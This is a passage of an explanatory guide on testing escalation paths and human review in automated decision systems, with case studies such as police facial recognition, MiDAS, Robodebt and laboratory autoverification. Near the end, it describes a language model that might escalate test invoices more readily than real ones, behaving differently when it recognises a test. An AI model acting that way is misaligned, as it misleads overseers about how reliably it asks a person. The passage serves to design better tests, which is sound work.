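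British police can compare a photo of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The software returns faces whose similarity score is above a cut-off. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), trained staff and investigators must check every possible match and look for other evidence before acting on it. With a lower cut-off, officers see more doubtful matches and must rely more on their own judgement.

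*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) reports that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council had the confidence cut-off for matches raised to a level that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

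The National Physical Laboratory, the government's measurement institute, reports tests of the same software in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in a test database of about 180,000 photos, so the correct result was no match. With a cut-off of 0.8, the software wrongly returned somebody in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, including 9.9% for Black women. With a cut-off of 0.9, it made no wrong matches.

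With the cut-off at 0.9, the software also found fewer of the people who were in the database, 91.9% compared with 99.9% with no cut-off. Black people were missed most often, at 13%, so the higher cut-off did not remove every difference between groups. The Home Office reports that the software finds over 99% at the setting police use, which implies a cut-off below 0.9. Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey what the current setting is.

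It is hard to tell whether police had lost mostly good leads or mostly bad ones. In the tests, a cut-off of 0.9 lost about 8% of correct matches, far too few to explain a fall from 56% to 14%. One possible reason for the gap is that real photos are often worse than the test photos, so correct matches score lower. Another is that the police database is about 100 times as large as the test one, which gives the software many more chances to find a stranger with a similar face. The complaints that Wilding and Boffey quote are about how useful the searches were, not how many of the lost matches were correct. The council needed that number to judge whether the higher cut-off was too strict.

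In this case, the organisation moved a cut-off after learning what was wrong with the lower setting, and relied on officers to catch the extra errors. In November 2026, police inspectors found that some investigators didn't know they had to make further enquiries before acting on a match, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police had questioned because of a wrong match.

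Few people outside the police could have objected to the reversal at the time. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office has since bought a replacement, and independent tests found settings at which its results showed no significant differences between groups.

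### Routes that skip the check

Doubtful invoices can also reach payment by a route that has no check. Suppose the router asks the review service to open a case for the plumber's invoice and gets no answer. Developers often write programs that log such an error and continue, which in this workflow means paying the invoice. If the router retries instead, the second attempt may go through a backup program that doesn't compare the score with the cut-off.

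A nightly batch job can cause the same failure if it pays every invoice due the next day without checking which ones are on hold. A second channel can also cause it if the company set up the cut-off for emailed invoices but forgot those that suppliers upload to its website.

A final check in the payment program is safer than fixing each route separately, because it also covers routes added later. The program pays an invoice only if the record contains a passing score or a clerk's approval for that exact amount. An invoice that arrives by an unexpected route has neither, so the program holds it. However, a fault in the records can also stop correct payments.

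Records can also make it look as if a person decided a case when a batch job did. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to detect benefit fraud. According to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the system's records showed the word "batch" wherever the software had moved a case forward. A staff member had opened three cases against one claimant, but the batch job decided them, going through the final stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. A witness for the agency nevertheless gave the opinion that an examiner had made the decisions. To show that a person reviewed a case, a log has to record who made the decision itself.

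### When silence counts as approval

Some review queues have a time limit, after which the workflow approves whatever is still waiting. This keeps work moving when a reviewer is ill or forgets a case, but it also approves cases without review whenever the queue is too long to clear in time.

Suppose 70 invoices a day go to a clerk who can review 60, oldest first, and the workflow approves any invoice that has waited three days. For about three weeks, the clerk still reaches every invoice in time. After that, the workflow approves about 10 invoices a day without review. The queue then stops growing at about 210 invoices, so a manager who watches only its length might think the problem has been fixed.

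If the workflow failed closed, the backlog would keep growing by 10 a day and suppliers would complain about late payments, but the company would see that it needed another clerk or a different cut-off. A time-out can also pass the invoice to a second reviewer, which avoids both an automatic payment and an indefinite wait.

Michigan's agency built a similar default into MiDAS, but it applied when the person under suspicion didn't respond. When the software found a mismatch between an employer's wage records and a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the result was a finding of intentional fraud. The software had no way to determine intent, and some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional.

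A claimant then had 30 days to appeal. After that, the agency demanded the money back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, and it could take tax refunds and wages.

People had many reasons not to reply. The agency didn't tell them in its new questionnaire that not replying would count as fraud, although its consultants had recommended clearer wording. One claimant said she was unaware of the questionnaire, which the agency had posted to her online account. More than a year later, the agency charged her $34,475, of which $28,380 was a penalty. Another had misreported her wages, which she said was a mistake, and had moved before the questionnaire arrived. Several letters to her came back undelivered, and the agency collected nearly $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages.

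Not replying to a questionnaire may be only weak evidence of fraud. Suppose 10% of the people who get one have committed fraud, and that 60% of them don't reply, compared with 50% of everyone else. Then about 12% of the people who don't reply have committed fraud, only two percentage points more than among everyone who got the questionnaire.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the software flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that 93% of the cases the state had reviewed so far were wrong. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. Missing data probably contributed. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records of a data-import fault that often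 left the system without information it needed to identify fraud.

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. But in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), an appeals court ruled in favour of two of the agency's supervisors, partly because the four remaining claimants had been sent notices and could have appealed before the state took any money.

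MiDAS had no confidence cut-off to mark a case as doubtful. It ran on fixed rules, which gave the harshest result when a claimant didn't reply. CSG, a consulting firm, had suggested that the software only recommend decisions and that an examiner review them. That design still favoured the software, because an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. Adding examiners wouldn't have been enough, because staff who decided cases themselves used the same rules, which required a finding of fraud if the claimant hadn't replied.

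Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, also treated a missing answer as confirmation. The government compared the income welfare recipients reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match, it asked the person to explain. When someone didn't reply, or couldn't provide old payslips, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

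That method produces false debts for anyone whose income varies. Suppose someone had no work for six months, claimed benefits, and then earned A$26,000 in the next six. Averaging spreads this over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so the person appears to have been earning while on benefits. CSG had recommended similar averaging in Michigan when the employer didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible information about earnings.

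In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people through its Robodebt scheme. Like MiDAS, Robodebt had no cut-off to separate well-supported debts from guesses. If it had failed closed, the government would have had to get payslips from employers or drop the claim. This would have taken a lot of staff time and left some genuine overpayments unrecovered.

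### Standing exemptions

People can also switch off a check for themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command, and users can approve some commands in advance. Anthropic published figures in August 2026 on how many had done so:

| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had set a standing approval for commands, June 2026 | 49.5% |
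| Those who had approved every command | 5% |
| Those who had approved a type of command so broad that it amounts to nearly the same | 43% |
| Users who had ever turned prompts off, or chosen not to see them again for commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started with prompts off | 25% |

The share with a standing approval was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check by default, so it had a reason to emphasise them. They also don't show how much harm the approvals caused. Most of the approvals were so broad that they covered risky commands, and many users had chosen to bypass the permission check this way. A standing approval for a harmless command can be sensible, since it saves attention for the risky ones.

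An invoice company might similarly exempt five trusted suppliers, who send 400 of its 1,000 daily invoices, from its confidence cut-off of 80. The cut-off would still be in the company's policy but would apply to only 600 invoices a day. The exemption might have been reasonable when a manager granted it, but that could change if a supplier changes its invoice layout or somebody changes the supplier's bank details.

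Exemptions are safer when they expire after a few months, apply only up to a certain amount, and stop applying when a supplier's bank details change. Anthropic's automatic mode has some limits of this kind. It suspends the broadest standing approvals until the user switches to another mode. Its automatic check should never approve certain actions, such as sending private data to an outside destination. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user. It therefore fails closed, but users get the interruptions they wanted to avoid.

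### Corrections that never reach the payment

A clerk's correction can get lost in several ways. The payment program may have copied the original $7,840 before the clerk changed it to $1,840. The review screen may save corrections only to a file for training the next model. Or the system may reread all unpaid invoices overnight and replace the clerk's amount with its own.

Such losses are hard to detect if the review screen sends a message only when the clerk changes something. An invoice with a lost correction then looks the same as one the clerk approved without changes, and the workflow pays the machine's amount in both cases. If the screen instead sends the approved amount every time, even when it matches the machine's, the payment program can hold any reviewed invoice for which no amount has arrived. Lost messages will delay some correct payments, but resending a message costs far less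 than a $6,000 overpayment.

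## How do injected inputs test the escalation path?

A company can find many of these faults by sending a doubtful invoice through the workflow on purpose and seeing where it goes. Somebody has to write down the correct route first, because otherwise a tester can easily decide that whatever the software did seems reasonable.

### One test from start to finish

To test the route that the plumber's invoice should have followed, the tester copies the creased scan and puts an invented supplier's name and bank details on it. The system read the original scan as $7,840 with a score of 62, so it will probably read the copy the same way. The tester writes down that the workflow should hold the invoice because it scores below 80, the clerk should see it the same day and change the amount to $1,840, and the payment program should receive $1,840.

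The tester then emails the scan to the address that suppliers use, so that it passes through the score, the rule and the router, where most of the failures in the last section occur. Putting it straight into the clerk's queue would be quicker but would skip all three. If suppliers can also upload invoices to a website, that route needs its own test.

From there the tester follows the invoice to the payment program, noting its score, the rule that held it, when it appeared on the clerk's screen, the amount the clerk approved and the amount the program was about to pay. Similarly, the College of American Pathologists' *Laboratory General Checklist* (2016) requires staff at accredited laboratories to check that results arrive correctly in the first system where a doctor would normally look for them. When a laboratory sets up a new connection, it should also check that corrected results arrive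 properly.

The tester also needs to check that the low score caused the hold. The invented supplier is new, so a rule about new suppliers might hold the invoice even if the confidence cut-off is switched off, and the test would seem to pass. To rule this out, the tester also sends a clean scan from the same supplier, with a different invoice number, which should score about 95 and go straight to payment. If the workflow holds both invoices, something other than the score is responsible. The second invoice also helps detect a workflow that holds everything, which would pass any test made up only of doubtful cases.

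Afterwards, the tester cancels both payments, removes the invoices from the accounts and checks that they have really gone.

### A suite for the invoice company

One invoice tests only one route, so to cover the rest the company needs a suite of test cases that it can rerun after every change. Suppose its rules hold any invoice that scores below 80, is for more than $10,000, or takes a supplier's 30-day total above $10,000. If the clerk doesn't get to a case in three days, it passes to a second reviewer.

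| Test invoice | Correct route | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| $500, score 79 | Clerk | Nobody has switched on the cut-off |
| $500, score 80 | Payment | The rule holds "80 or below" |
| $500, score 81 | Payment | The cut-off is too high |
| $500, score 9 | Clerk | The program compares scores as text |
| $500, no score | Clerk | The rule looks only for low scores |
| $500, score 620 | Clerk, with an alert to the software team | The program accepts impossible scores |
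| $10,000, score 99 | Payment | The value trigger starts at $10,000 instead of above it |
| $10,001, score 99 | Clerk | A high score cancels the value trigger |
| Three of $4,000 from one supplier, all scoring 99 | Payment for two, clerk for the third | The program checks each invoice separately |
| $500, score 62, with 60 invoices already waiting | Waits unpaid | Overflow from the queue goes to payment |
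| $500, score 62, with the clerk away for three days | Second reviewer | The time-out approves the invoice |
| Reads as $7,840, score 62; clerk enters $1,840 | Payment of $1,840 | The correction doesn't reach the payment record |

Invoices scoring 62 and 95 would take the right route even if the rule held scores of "80 or below", compared scores as text, or let invoices without a score through. Adding a score of 80, a score of 9 and a missing score would reveal all three faults. The invoice that scores 81 mainly helps with diagnosis. If the workflow holds the 80 but pays the 81, the comparison is slightly wrong. If it holds both, the cut-off is probably too high.

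Every row needs its own invented supplier. If one supplier sent all 14 invoices, its 30-day total would soon pass $10,000, and the workflow would then hold everything for that reason.

The rows about the queue take more preparation. To test the three-day limit, the tester can wait three days or shorten the limit for the test. Shortening it is quicker, but the test then doesn't cover the limit used for real invoices, so somebody has to check that setting separately.

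Testers can also create cases by causing faults in the connections between programs. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, a guide for companies that run AI agents, recommends causing faults such as time-outs when one agent hands work to another, duplicate messages, late approvals and changes in the format of incoming data. With late approvals and format changes, the workflow may give a wrong result even though every component is working normally. The invoice company could deliver the clerk's approval twice and check that the supplier is paid only once.

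### How laboratories test automatic release

Clinical laboratories have the most developed practice, because many of them release results automatically unless a rule holds them, which is also how the invoice company works. Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025) set out a two-phase test in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics of the Croatian Society*.

In the first phase, staff enter simulated results and note whether the software would release each one. For each type of test, they enter values above, below and exactly at every limit. They also enter impossible values, implausible patient ages, results with error messages from the analyser, a set with one result missing, and cases that break several rules at once. The recommended test sheet includes both cases the software should hold and cases it should release, such as a result with an analyser message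 that doesn't affect the measurement. In the second phase, staff compare the software's decisions on patients' results with their own, paying most attention to results the software would release but a person wouldn't.

Gao and colleagues' thyroid study followed much the same order. Most of the 307 simulated patients whose results the software correctly held had an obvious disorder, such as an overactive (132) or underactive (117) thyroid. Only three had a simulated measurement error, in which antibodies in the patient's blood distort the result. The simulation therefore thoroughly tested whether the software detected unusual hormone levels, but did little to test whether it detected measurement errors.

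A five-day trial on 5,913 real specimens followed. Staff checked a tenth of the 1,373 specimens that the software held, about 137, and found none that it should have released. But in the next three months of routine use, Gao and colleagues checked 381 held specimens and found 36, or 9%, that the software had held only because a value lay outside limits they now considered too tight. If 9% of the holds in the trial had been unnecessary, the sample would almost certainly have included some, so the reviewers had probably changed their minds about what counts as unnecessary. Simulated cases can show that software follows its limits, but people still have to decide whether those limits are sensible.

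The largest set of rules comes from an older study, *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2021), in which a Chinese laboratory group wrote 833 rules for 30 tests. Each new rule started as "pending". When a real report reached it, the system prompted a technician to check whether the rule's decision was correct. Technicians made 3,814 of these checks, between four and five per rule on average. They confirmed 782 rules and deleted 51, or 6.1% (misprinted in the paper as 0.06%).

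Human entry errors caused 63.3% of the failures, and errors in the program's code caused 8.4%. In the paper's example of an entry error, somebody had typed a letter in the wrong case, so the rule never gave a warning. A rule that never fires lets every case through, and nobody would notice the fault by reading the list of rules.

Passing this stage didn't yet allow the software to release anything. For each test, reviewers first had to issue a set number of reports, such as 3,000, that the software had passed and they had left unchanged. If a reviewer corrected a passed result because a rule was wrong or missing, the count went back to zero and automatic release stopped. Similarly, if a clerk or an auditor has to correct an invoice that the software passed, an invoice company's workflow could send all invoices with that layout to a person until somebody finds the cause.

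This second stage produced 47 recorded reasons for changes, of which 15 were unsuitable limits and 18 were missing rules. For example, no rule checked when the nurse had taken the sample for cortisol, a hormone that rises and falls over the day. None of the reasons was a rule that ran incorrectly, since Jin and colleagues had already removed the faulty rules, leaving gaps in the rules themselves. A test suite based on the list of rules can't find such gaps, because it has no test for a rule that doesn't exist.

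For the hepatitis B tests, which had 65 rules, checking 3,000 reports took 275 hours, compared with 452 hours when staff recorded everything by hand. Reading and comparing the reports took 240 hours with either method.

Item GEN.43875 in the 2016 edition of the College of American Pathologists' *Laboratory General Checklist* requires a laboratory to validate the automatic release of results at the start, then test it at least once a year and after any change that could affect the rules. The tests must include previously measured specimens that challenge the rules, such as ones with dangerously high values. A 2009 edition, quoted in the Siemens Healthineers training course *General Laboratory*, had the same timetable. The college published a newer edition in 2025, so a laboratory should check the current wording.

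The 2016 edition also requires the software to hold a result if the software doesn't recognise a warning from the analyser. Similarly, an invoice with a warning code that isn't in the company's rules would make a good addition to the invoice suite.

China's standard, WS/T 616-2018, calls for much more evidence. According to Jin and colleagues, the first validation should last at least three months, cover at least 50,000 reports, or both. The yearly re-check should last at least 10 working days, cover at least 5,000 reports, or both. The Croatian recommendations call for a check after any change to the rules or measurements and, at first, at least once a year.

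Most of these laboratories worked from the guidelines of CLSI, an American standards institute. CLSI's *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines* (2019) covers design and validation, and the institute confirmed it without changes in June 2025. CLSI notes that its companion guideline on release algorithms does not cover how to confirm that a result has been delivered. A laboratory that follows only that guideline could test its rules thoroughly and still fail to notice that a result never reached the doctor.

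### Test copy, shadow running or the live system

A company can test the workflow in three ways. It can use a test copy, which is a separate installation with its own data. It can use shadow running, in which the software processes real cases but its decisions have no effect because people still decide every case. Or it can use live injection, in which the tester sends test cases into the workflow that handles real ones.

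| Fault | Test copy | Shadow running | Live injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule treats a score of 80 wrongly | Finds it | Finds it only if a real invoice scores 80 | Finds it only if the tester can produce a score of 80 |
| Somebody has switched off the cut-off in the live system | Misses it | Misses it if it happens after the shadow period | Finds it |
| Nobody has written a rule for some type of error | Misses it | Finds it if the error occurs and a reviewer notices | Misses it |
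| The clerk's correction gets lost | Finds it if the copy includes the payment program | Misses it | Finds it |
| A full queue overflows into payment | Finds it | Misses it | Could find it, but would delay real invoices |

A study of blood-clotting tests shows why the third row is the main argument for shadow running. In *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2019) first ran 246 abnormal results from their hospital's records through the rules, and the software held every one. They then ran it for a month on separate computers that sent nothing to patients' records, while two members of staff reviewed every sample as usual. The software passed 10,828 of 13,949 samples, including five that the reviewers would have stopped.

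All five samples apparently contained a small or partial clot that the analyser hadn't detected. Each measurement was within its own limits, but the combination was suspicious. The laboratory added a rule about such combinations, and in the next month the software passed 11,257 samples without a mistake. The rule probably helped, because if it had made no difference, the chance of all five errors falling in the first month would have been about 3%.

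The rules also created unnecessary work that same month. Wang and colleagues found nothing wrong with 2,263 of the 3,121 samples the software held. A suite of invented cases can't produce this figure, because it depends on the mix of cases that actually arrives.

Shadow running tests rare cases poorly. Gao and colleagues had ten rules for implausible combinations of hormone levels. In three weeks of routine use, with 17,812 specimens, those rules accounted for only about 16 holds, or 0.4% of the total, so some of the rules may not have been triggered at all. A tester could check all ten in an afternoon with simulated patients.

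Shadow running can also influence the reviewers it relies on. A specialist who can see that the software approves a result, as in Çinpolat's laboratory, may look less closely, which would make the two agree more often than they should. Hiding the software's decision until the specialist has decided avoids this but adds a step.

Staff at Çinpolat's laboratory validated one test at a time over about six months. They switched on automatic release for the first tests in February 2023, before the rest were ready, and finished in May. For rules that compare related results, such as two kinds of cholesterol, Çinpolat reports that the laboratory waited until all the related tests had passed. The invoice company would similarly have to test its currency conversion before relying on a limit in dollars.

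A test copy is the safest place to switch off parts of the system. AWS distinguishes between a shared test environment, where teams find faults in new software sooner, and a separate one for experiments, where a deliberate failure can do less damage. However, tests on a copy can miss changes to the live system. If an administrator turns off the low-score check in the live system, the nightly tests can still pass in the copy.

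For this reason the company needs at least a few live injections, even if it runs most of the suite elsewhere. The live system should not let anyone set scores by hand, because somebody could use the same feature to get a doubtful invoice paid. Live tests can use scans that have previously scored well below or well above 80, and the company can test the exact boundaries in the copy.

### Keeping test cases out of payments and records

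Every step of a live workflow except the last should process a test invoice as if it were real. The payment program, which is the last step, can keep a list of test invoice numbers, record what it would have paid for each, and send no money. If the router removed the test invoices instead, nobody would learn whether the steps after it work.

A list of exact numbers is safer than a search for the word "test", which would also block payments to a real supplier called Test Valley Plumbing. The invented suppliers' bank accounts should belong to the company, so that if the block fails, the money only moves between its own accounts.

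The most obvious risk is financial, but test data can also distort the company's records. The suite's 14 invoices total nearly $44,000. If they all ran live on one day, they could push total payments over a daily limit and delay payments to real suppliers. They would also lower the automation rate from 97% to about 96%, since 9 of the 14 should go to a person. If the company trains its model on the clerk's corrections, the training data will include corrections to invoices from fictitious suppliers.

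Leftover data can also spoil the next test. If last month's test invoices are still in the accounts, a check for duplicates may hold this month's copies, and the tester will think the confidence cut-off is working. New invoice numbers and a separate log of the tests both help. The log also lets an auditor see why some numbers are missing from the accounts.

In a hospital, an invented result in a real patient's record could lead to the wrong treatment. Real results could also go out under rules nobody has finished testing. If a laboratory runs its release rules in the analyser, or in software that connects it to the laboratory's main system, Rimac and colleagues advise making sure that the main system doesn't send results on automatically during the tests. If the rules run in the main system, the vendor can sometimes supply a test database.

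They also want a way to stop automatic release at any moment, and CAP's checklist requires a procedure for suspending it quickly. The invoice company should have such a stop before its first live test. It should also test the stop by using it at a quiet time and confirming that the next invoice stays unpaid, however high its score.

### When the suite goes out of date

Suppose the company raises its cut-off from 80 to 85. The test invoice that scores 80 should now go to the clerk, so the expected route in the suite is wrong. If the company updates it by running the suite and saving whatever the software does as the new correct answer, any fault in the new rule becomes part of the expected result.

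The expected routes should come from a written policy instead, so somebody has to keep that policy current. In 2021, CAP began requiring laboratories to record their current release rules in enough detail to help if the system fails (Goodman and Sarewitz, *2021 CAP Accreditation Checklists Update*, 2021). Jin and colleagues' software was stricter and didn't let anyone edit a rule. To change one, staff had to delete it and write another, which then had to pass the tests from the beginning.

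Test suites also become outdated because the inputs change. Test invoices made from 2024 layouts are a poor test of how the workflow handles a supplier that changed its layout this spring. AWS recommends adding a test after every failure in live operation and reviewing the suite each quarter. That stops old failures from recurring unnoticed, but it doesn't help with new ones.

The automation rate can give an early warning. MLO's *Auto-verification rules—now what?*, an article in a laboratory trade magazine, advises checking regularly for unexpected changes in the share of results that the software releases. If the invoice company's rate rises from 97% to 99.5% in a week while every test still passes, the test suite is probably missing a problem.

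### When staff or models recognise a test

Software with fixed rules processes a test invoice like any other, but a person or model making a judgement may handle it differently if it is recognisable as a test.

A clerk who recognises an invented supplier may take unusual care over the invoice, or may approve it without reading because no money is involved. In the first case, the test makes the company's reviews look better than they are. In the second, the clerk's correction never gets made, so the tester can't tell whether a correction would have reached the payment program. (Measuring how often clerks catch errors takes a different test, with seeded errors.)

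Laboratories have the same problem with proficiency tests, in which staff measure specimens sent by an outside body. CAP has laboratories mix these specimens into the routine workload, and Goodman and Sarewitz suggest rotating them among the staff who normally do the work. Laboratories can also assess staff with blind specimens, such as patients' samples with the names removed, which are harder to recognise as tests because they are real samples.

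The invoice company can likewise make its test invoices by changing the supplier, numbers and dates on old ones. It should send them at ordinary times, since a batch of 14 on the first Monday of each month would be easy to spot. Staff should know that tests take place but don't need to know when.

A language model could also behave differently when an invoice looks artificial, for example when the supplier is called Sample Company and its address is 123 Main Street. This matters most when the model decides whether to ask a person. If it asks more readily about invoices that look invented, the test will make escalation seem more reliable than it is. A company can check for this by comparing escalation rates for test invoices and real ones. If the model escalates 90% of test invoices with an unreadable total but only 60% of real ones, the test overstates how reliably it escalates. Similar rates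 would be reassuring, though a comparison of only a few dozen invoices could miss a fairly large difference.

### Testing the score as well as the router

When a tester sets a score of 79 by hand, the test shows what the workflow does with that score, but not whether the AI would give a low score to an invoice it has misread. In Wang and colleagues' laboratory, the software held any sample that the analyser had marked as clotted. A test using a simulated result with that mark would have passed, but the analyser never marked those five samples.

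To test the earlier steps, the tester has to start with a difficult document. Çinpolat's laboratory similarly tested blood specimens with burst red cells, which can distort some measurements, and others with very high or very low values. When staff had no suitable specimen, they made one by adding an interfering substance or more of the substance they were measuring.

The invoice company can print old invoices with known totals, crease them, spill coffee on them and scan them badly. The correct route depends on how the AI reads each one. If it reads $1,840 correctly despite the crease and gives the reading a confidence score of 90, the workflow should pay the invoice. The test fails only when a wrong amount goes to payment.

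Suppose the company does this with 40 invoices:

| | Sent to the clerk | Paid without review |
|---|---|---|
| Amount read correctly | 6 | 22 |
| Amount misread | 9 | 3 |

The AI misread 12 totals, and the cut-off stopped 9 of them. The router worked correctly in all 40 cases, so a test suite with scores set by hand would have passed. The next step depends on the confidence scores of the three misread totals that got through. If they scored 81, 83 and 84, a cut-off of 85 would have stopped them. If they all scored 97, the company needs another kind of check, such as comparing the total with the purchase order.

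Three of the 25 invoices paid without review (12%) were wrong, but that isn't an estimate of the company's released error rate, because the tester chose and damaged these invoices to make them hard to read. Most supplier invoices are much easier to read.

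## How many tests are enough, and how often?

The number of tests needed depends on whether the part under test always behaves the same way. Comparing a score with 80 gives the same result every time for the same score and settings, so the company needs one test invoice for each branch and each boundary. Rerunning the same 14 invoices is useful only if something has changed. The AI's readings and the clerk's reviews vary from case to case, so a single success proves little and the company needs to test a sample.

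A second program can also check fixed logic on every real case. HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024) describes how Hong Kong's banking regulator reviewed the software that banks use to detect possible money laundering. The review rebuilt the banks' detection rules from their written specifications and compared the resulting alerts with the real ones. Most of the rules worked as intended. The invoice company could do the same every night for all 1,000 invoices, because comparing numbers takes almost no computing time. This check would find a faulty rule but not a misleading score, since both programs would use the same scores.

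A language model that decides when to escalate needs to be tested on a sample of cases, even if its instructions never change. A test of how it handles unreadable invoices should use 59 different ones, because sending the same invoice 59 times only shows how consistently the model handles that invoice.

### What a run of passes can prove

The zero-failure formula, which gave the number of error-free outputs needed to approve a cut-off, also applies to tests of routing. To rule out a failure rate of q with 95% confidence, the number of passes needed, with no failures, is

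n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

As before, that means 59 tests for a failure rate of 5% and 299 for 1%. If 59 different doubtful invoices all reach the clerk, the company can be 95% confident that the path loses fewer than one in twenty invoices of that kind. At 30 doubtful invoices a day, it could still lose one or two a day.

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) solve the formula for the failure rate. After n passes and no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). They warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no harm. In their example, a cancer drug permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients, and researchers add a second treatment to prevent this. If seven patients get both and none loses any hearing, the researchers can say with 90% confidence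 only that the rate of hearing loss is below 31%.

Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same 95% limit without logarithms. This shortcut comes from drug safety, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* calls it the rule of 3.

Gao and colleagues rechecked 151 of the 4,540 released thyroid results and found no errors, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at 2.0%, or about 90 wrong results. Over the next three months the software released results for 43,224 specimens, where a 2% error rate would mean about 860 mistakes. There may well have been none, but 151 checks are too few to establish that.

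Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, had even fewer cases. Their software sorts photographs of steel surfaces into six kinds of defect. It acts alone only if its confidence is at least 0.90 and its first choice is at least 0.10 ahead of its second. Of 270 test images, 33 qualified, and the software was right on all 33. It sent both of its errors to review. The researchers give a 95% interval for the accuracy of automatic decisions that runs from 89.4% to 100%, so as many as one in ten could be wrong. (The formula above gives a lower limit of 91.3%. Their interval is wider because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, not 5% at one.)

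Their results also suggest that the cut-off was much too strict. Both errors scored below 0.60, and the answers were right for all 223 images that scored between 0.60 and 0.90. A cut-off of 0.60 would have automated 256 decisions without an error, lowering the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.2%. But anyone who picks that cut-off now has already seen the answers, so the cut-off needs to be tested on new images.

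The limit also applies only to cases like those in the sample. Mild blur, noise and brightness changes in the images reduced overall accuracy from 99.3% to 87.8%, and stronger distortion reduced it to below 40%.

### How often to test the path

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems have a similar problem with silent failures. A valve that should close in an emergency can stick open, and nobody will know until a test or an emergency. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives a standard formula taken from the functional safety standard BS EN 61508-6:

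average unavailability ≈ failure rate × test interval / 2

Unavailability is the share of time during which the protection doesn't work. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive a formula for its average from a constant failure rate λ. The chance that a device has failed by time t after a successful test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. Over an interval of length T, this chance rises from zero to about λT and averages about λT/2. A fault is as likely to start early in the interval as late, so on average it lasts for half the interval.

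Suppose the invoice company has one silent failure a year, during which all 30 doubtful invoices a day go out unreviewed. As in the earlier example, 10 of the 30 are wrong and each error costs $200, so each day of failure costs $2,000 minus the $120 saved on review, or $1,880. Suppose also that each end-to-end test costs $50 in staff time.

| Time between tests | Average time before a test finds the fault | Doubtful invoices not reviewed | Loss per failure | Tests per year | Total per year |
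|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 days | 15 | $940 | $18,250 | $19,190 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 105 | $6,580 | $2,600 | $9,180 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 450 | $28,200 | $600 | $28,800 |
| 91 days | 45.5 days | 1,365 | $85,540 | $200 | $85,740 |

With quarterly tests, the path would be broken about 12% of the time on average, compared with 1% for weekly tests. The cheapest interval is about 4.4 days, at which the tests and the losses each cost about $4,100 a year. Weekly tests cost only slightly more in total, so the company doesn't need to get the interval exactly right.

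HSE limits the formula to systems that have to act no more than about once a year, because the aim is to find a fault before an emergency. The invoice company doesn't meet that condition. It receives a doubtful invoice every 48 minutes on average, day and night, so a fault will nearly always do some damage before a test finds it. The formula still gives the share of time that the path is broken, but the company should plan around the number of unreviewed invoices.

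The company can avoid most of the damage by paying suppliers in one daily run and sending a test invoice through just before it. If the test fails, the company holds the payments. At $5 a day, an automated test would cost $1,825 a year, much less than the weekly tests plus the losses they fail to prevent.

A fault lasts until someone repairs it, so Lundteigen and Rausand add a second term, the failure rate multiplied by the average repair time. If a repair takes two days and payments continue meanwhile, the company pays another 60 doubtful invoices, for a total of 165 per failure with weekly tests. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a safety valve in an undersea well, which operators test every six months and which takes a month to repair. By the two formulas, the repair adds about a third to the time without protection. The second term disappears if the operator stops the process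 during the repair, which for the invoice company means holding payments.

Frequent tests of one part can't make up for rare tests of another. HSE illustrates this with invented figures for a valve. If operators only test the valve fully every four years, its unavailability is 3.2%. Adding a partial test every three months, which covers just over half the failures, lowers this to 1.5%. Running the partial test every hour would lower it only to 1.4%, because nearly all the remaining risk lies in the parts it doesn't cover.

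An automatic test of the invoice workflow might similarly stop at the clerk's queue. If half of all failures occur after the queue and the company tests the later steps only once a quarter, failures last at least 23 days on average, however often the automatic test runs.

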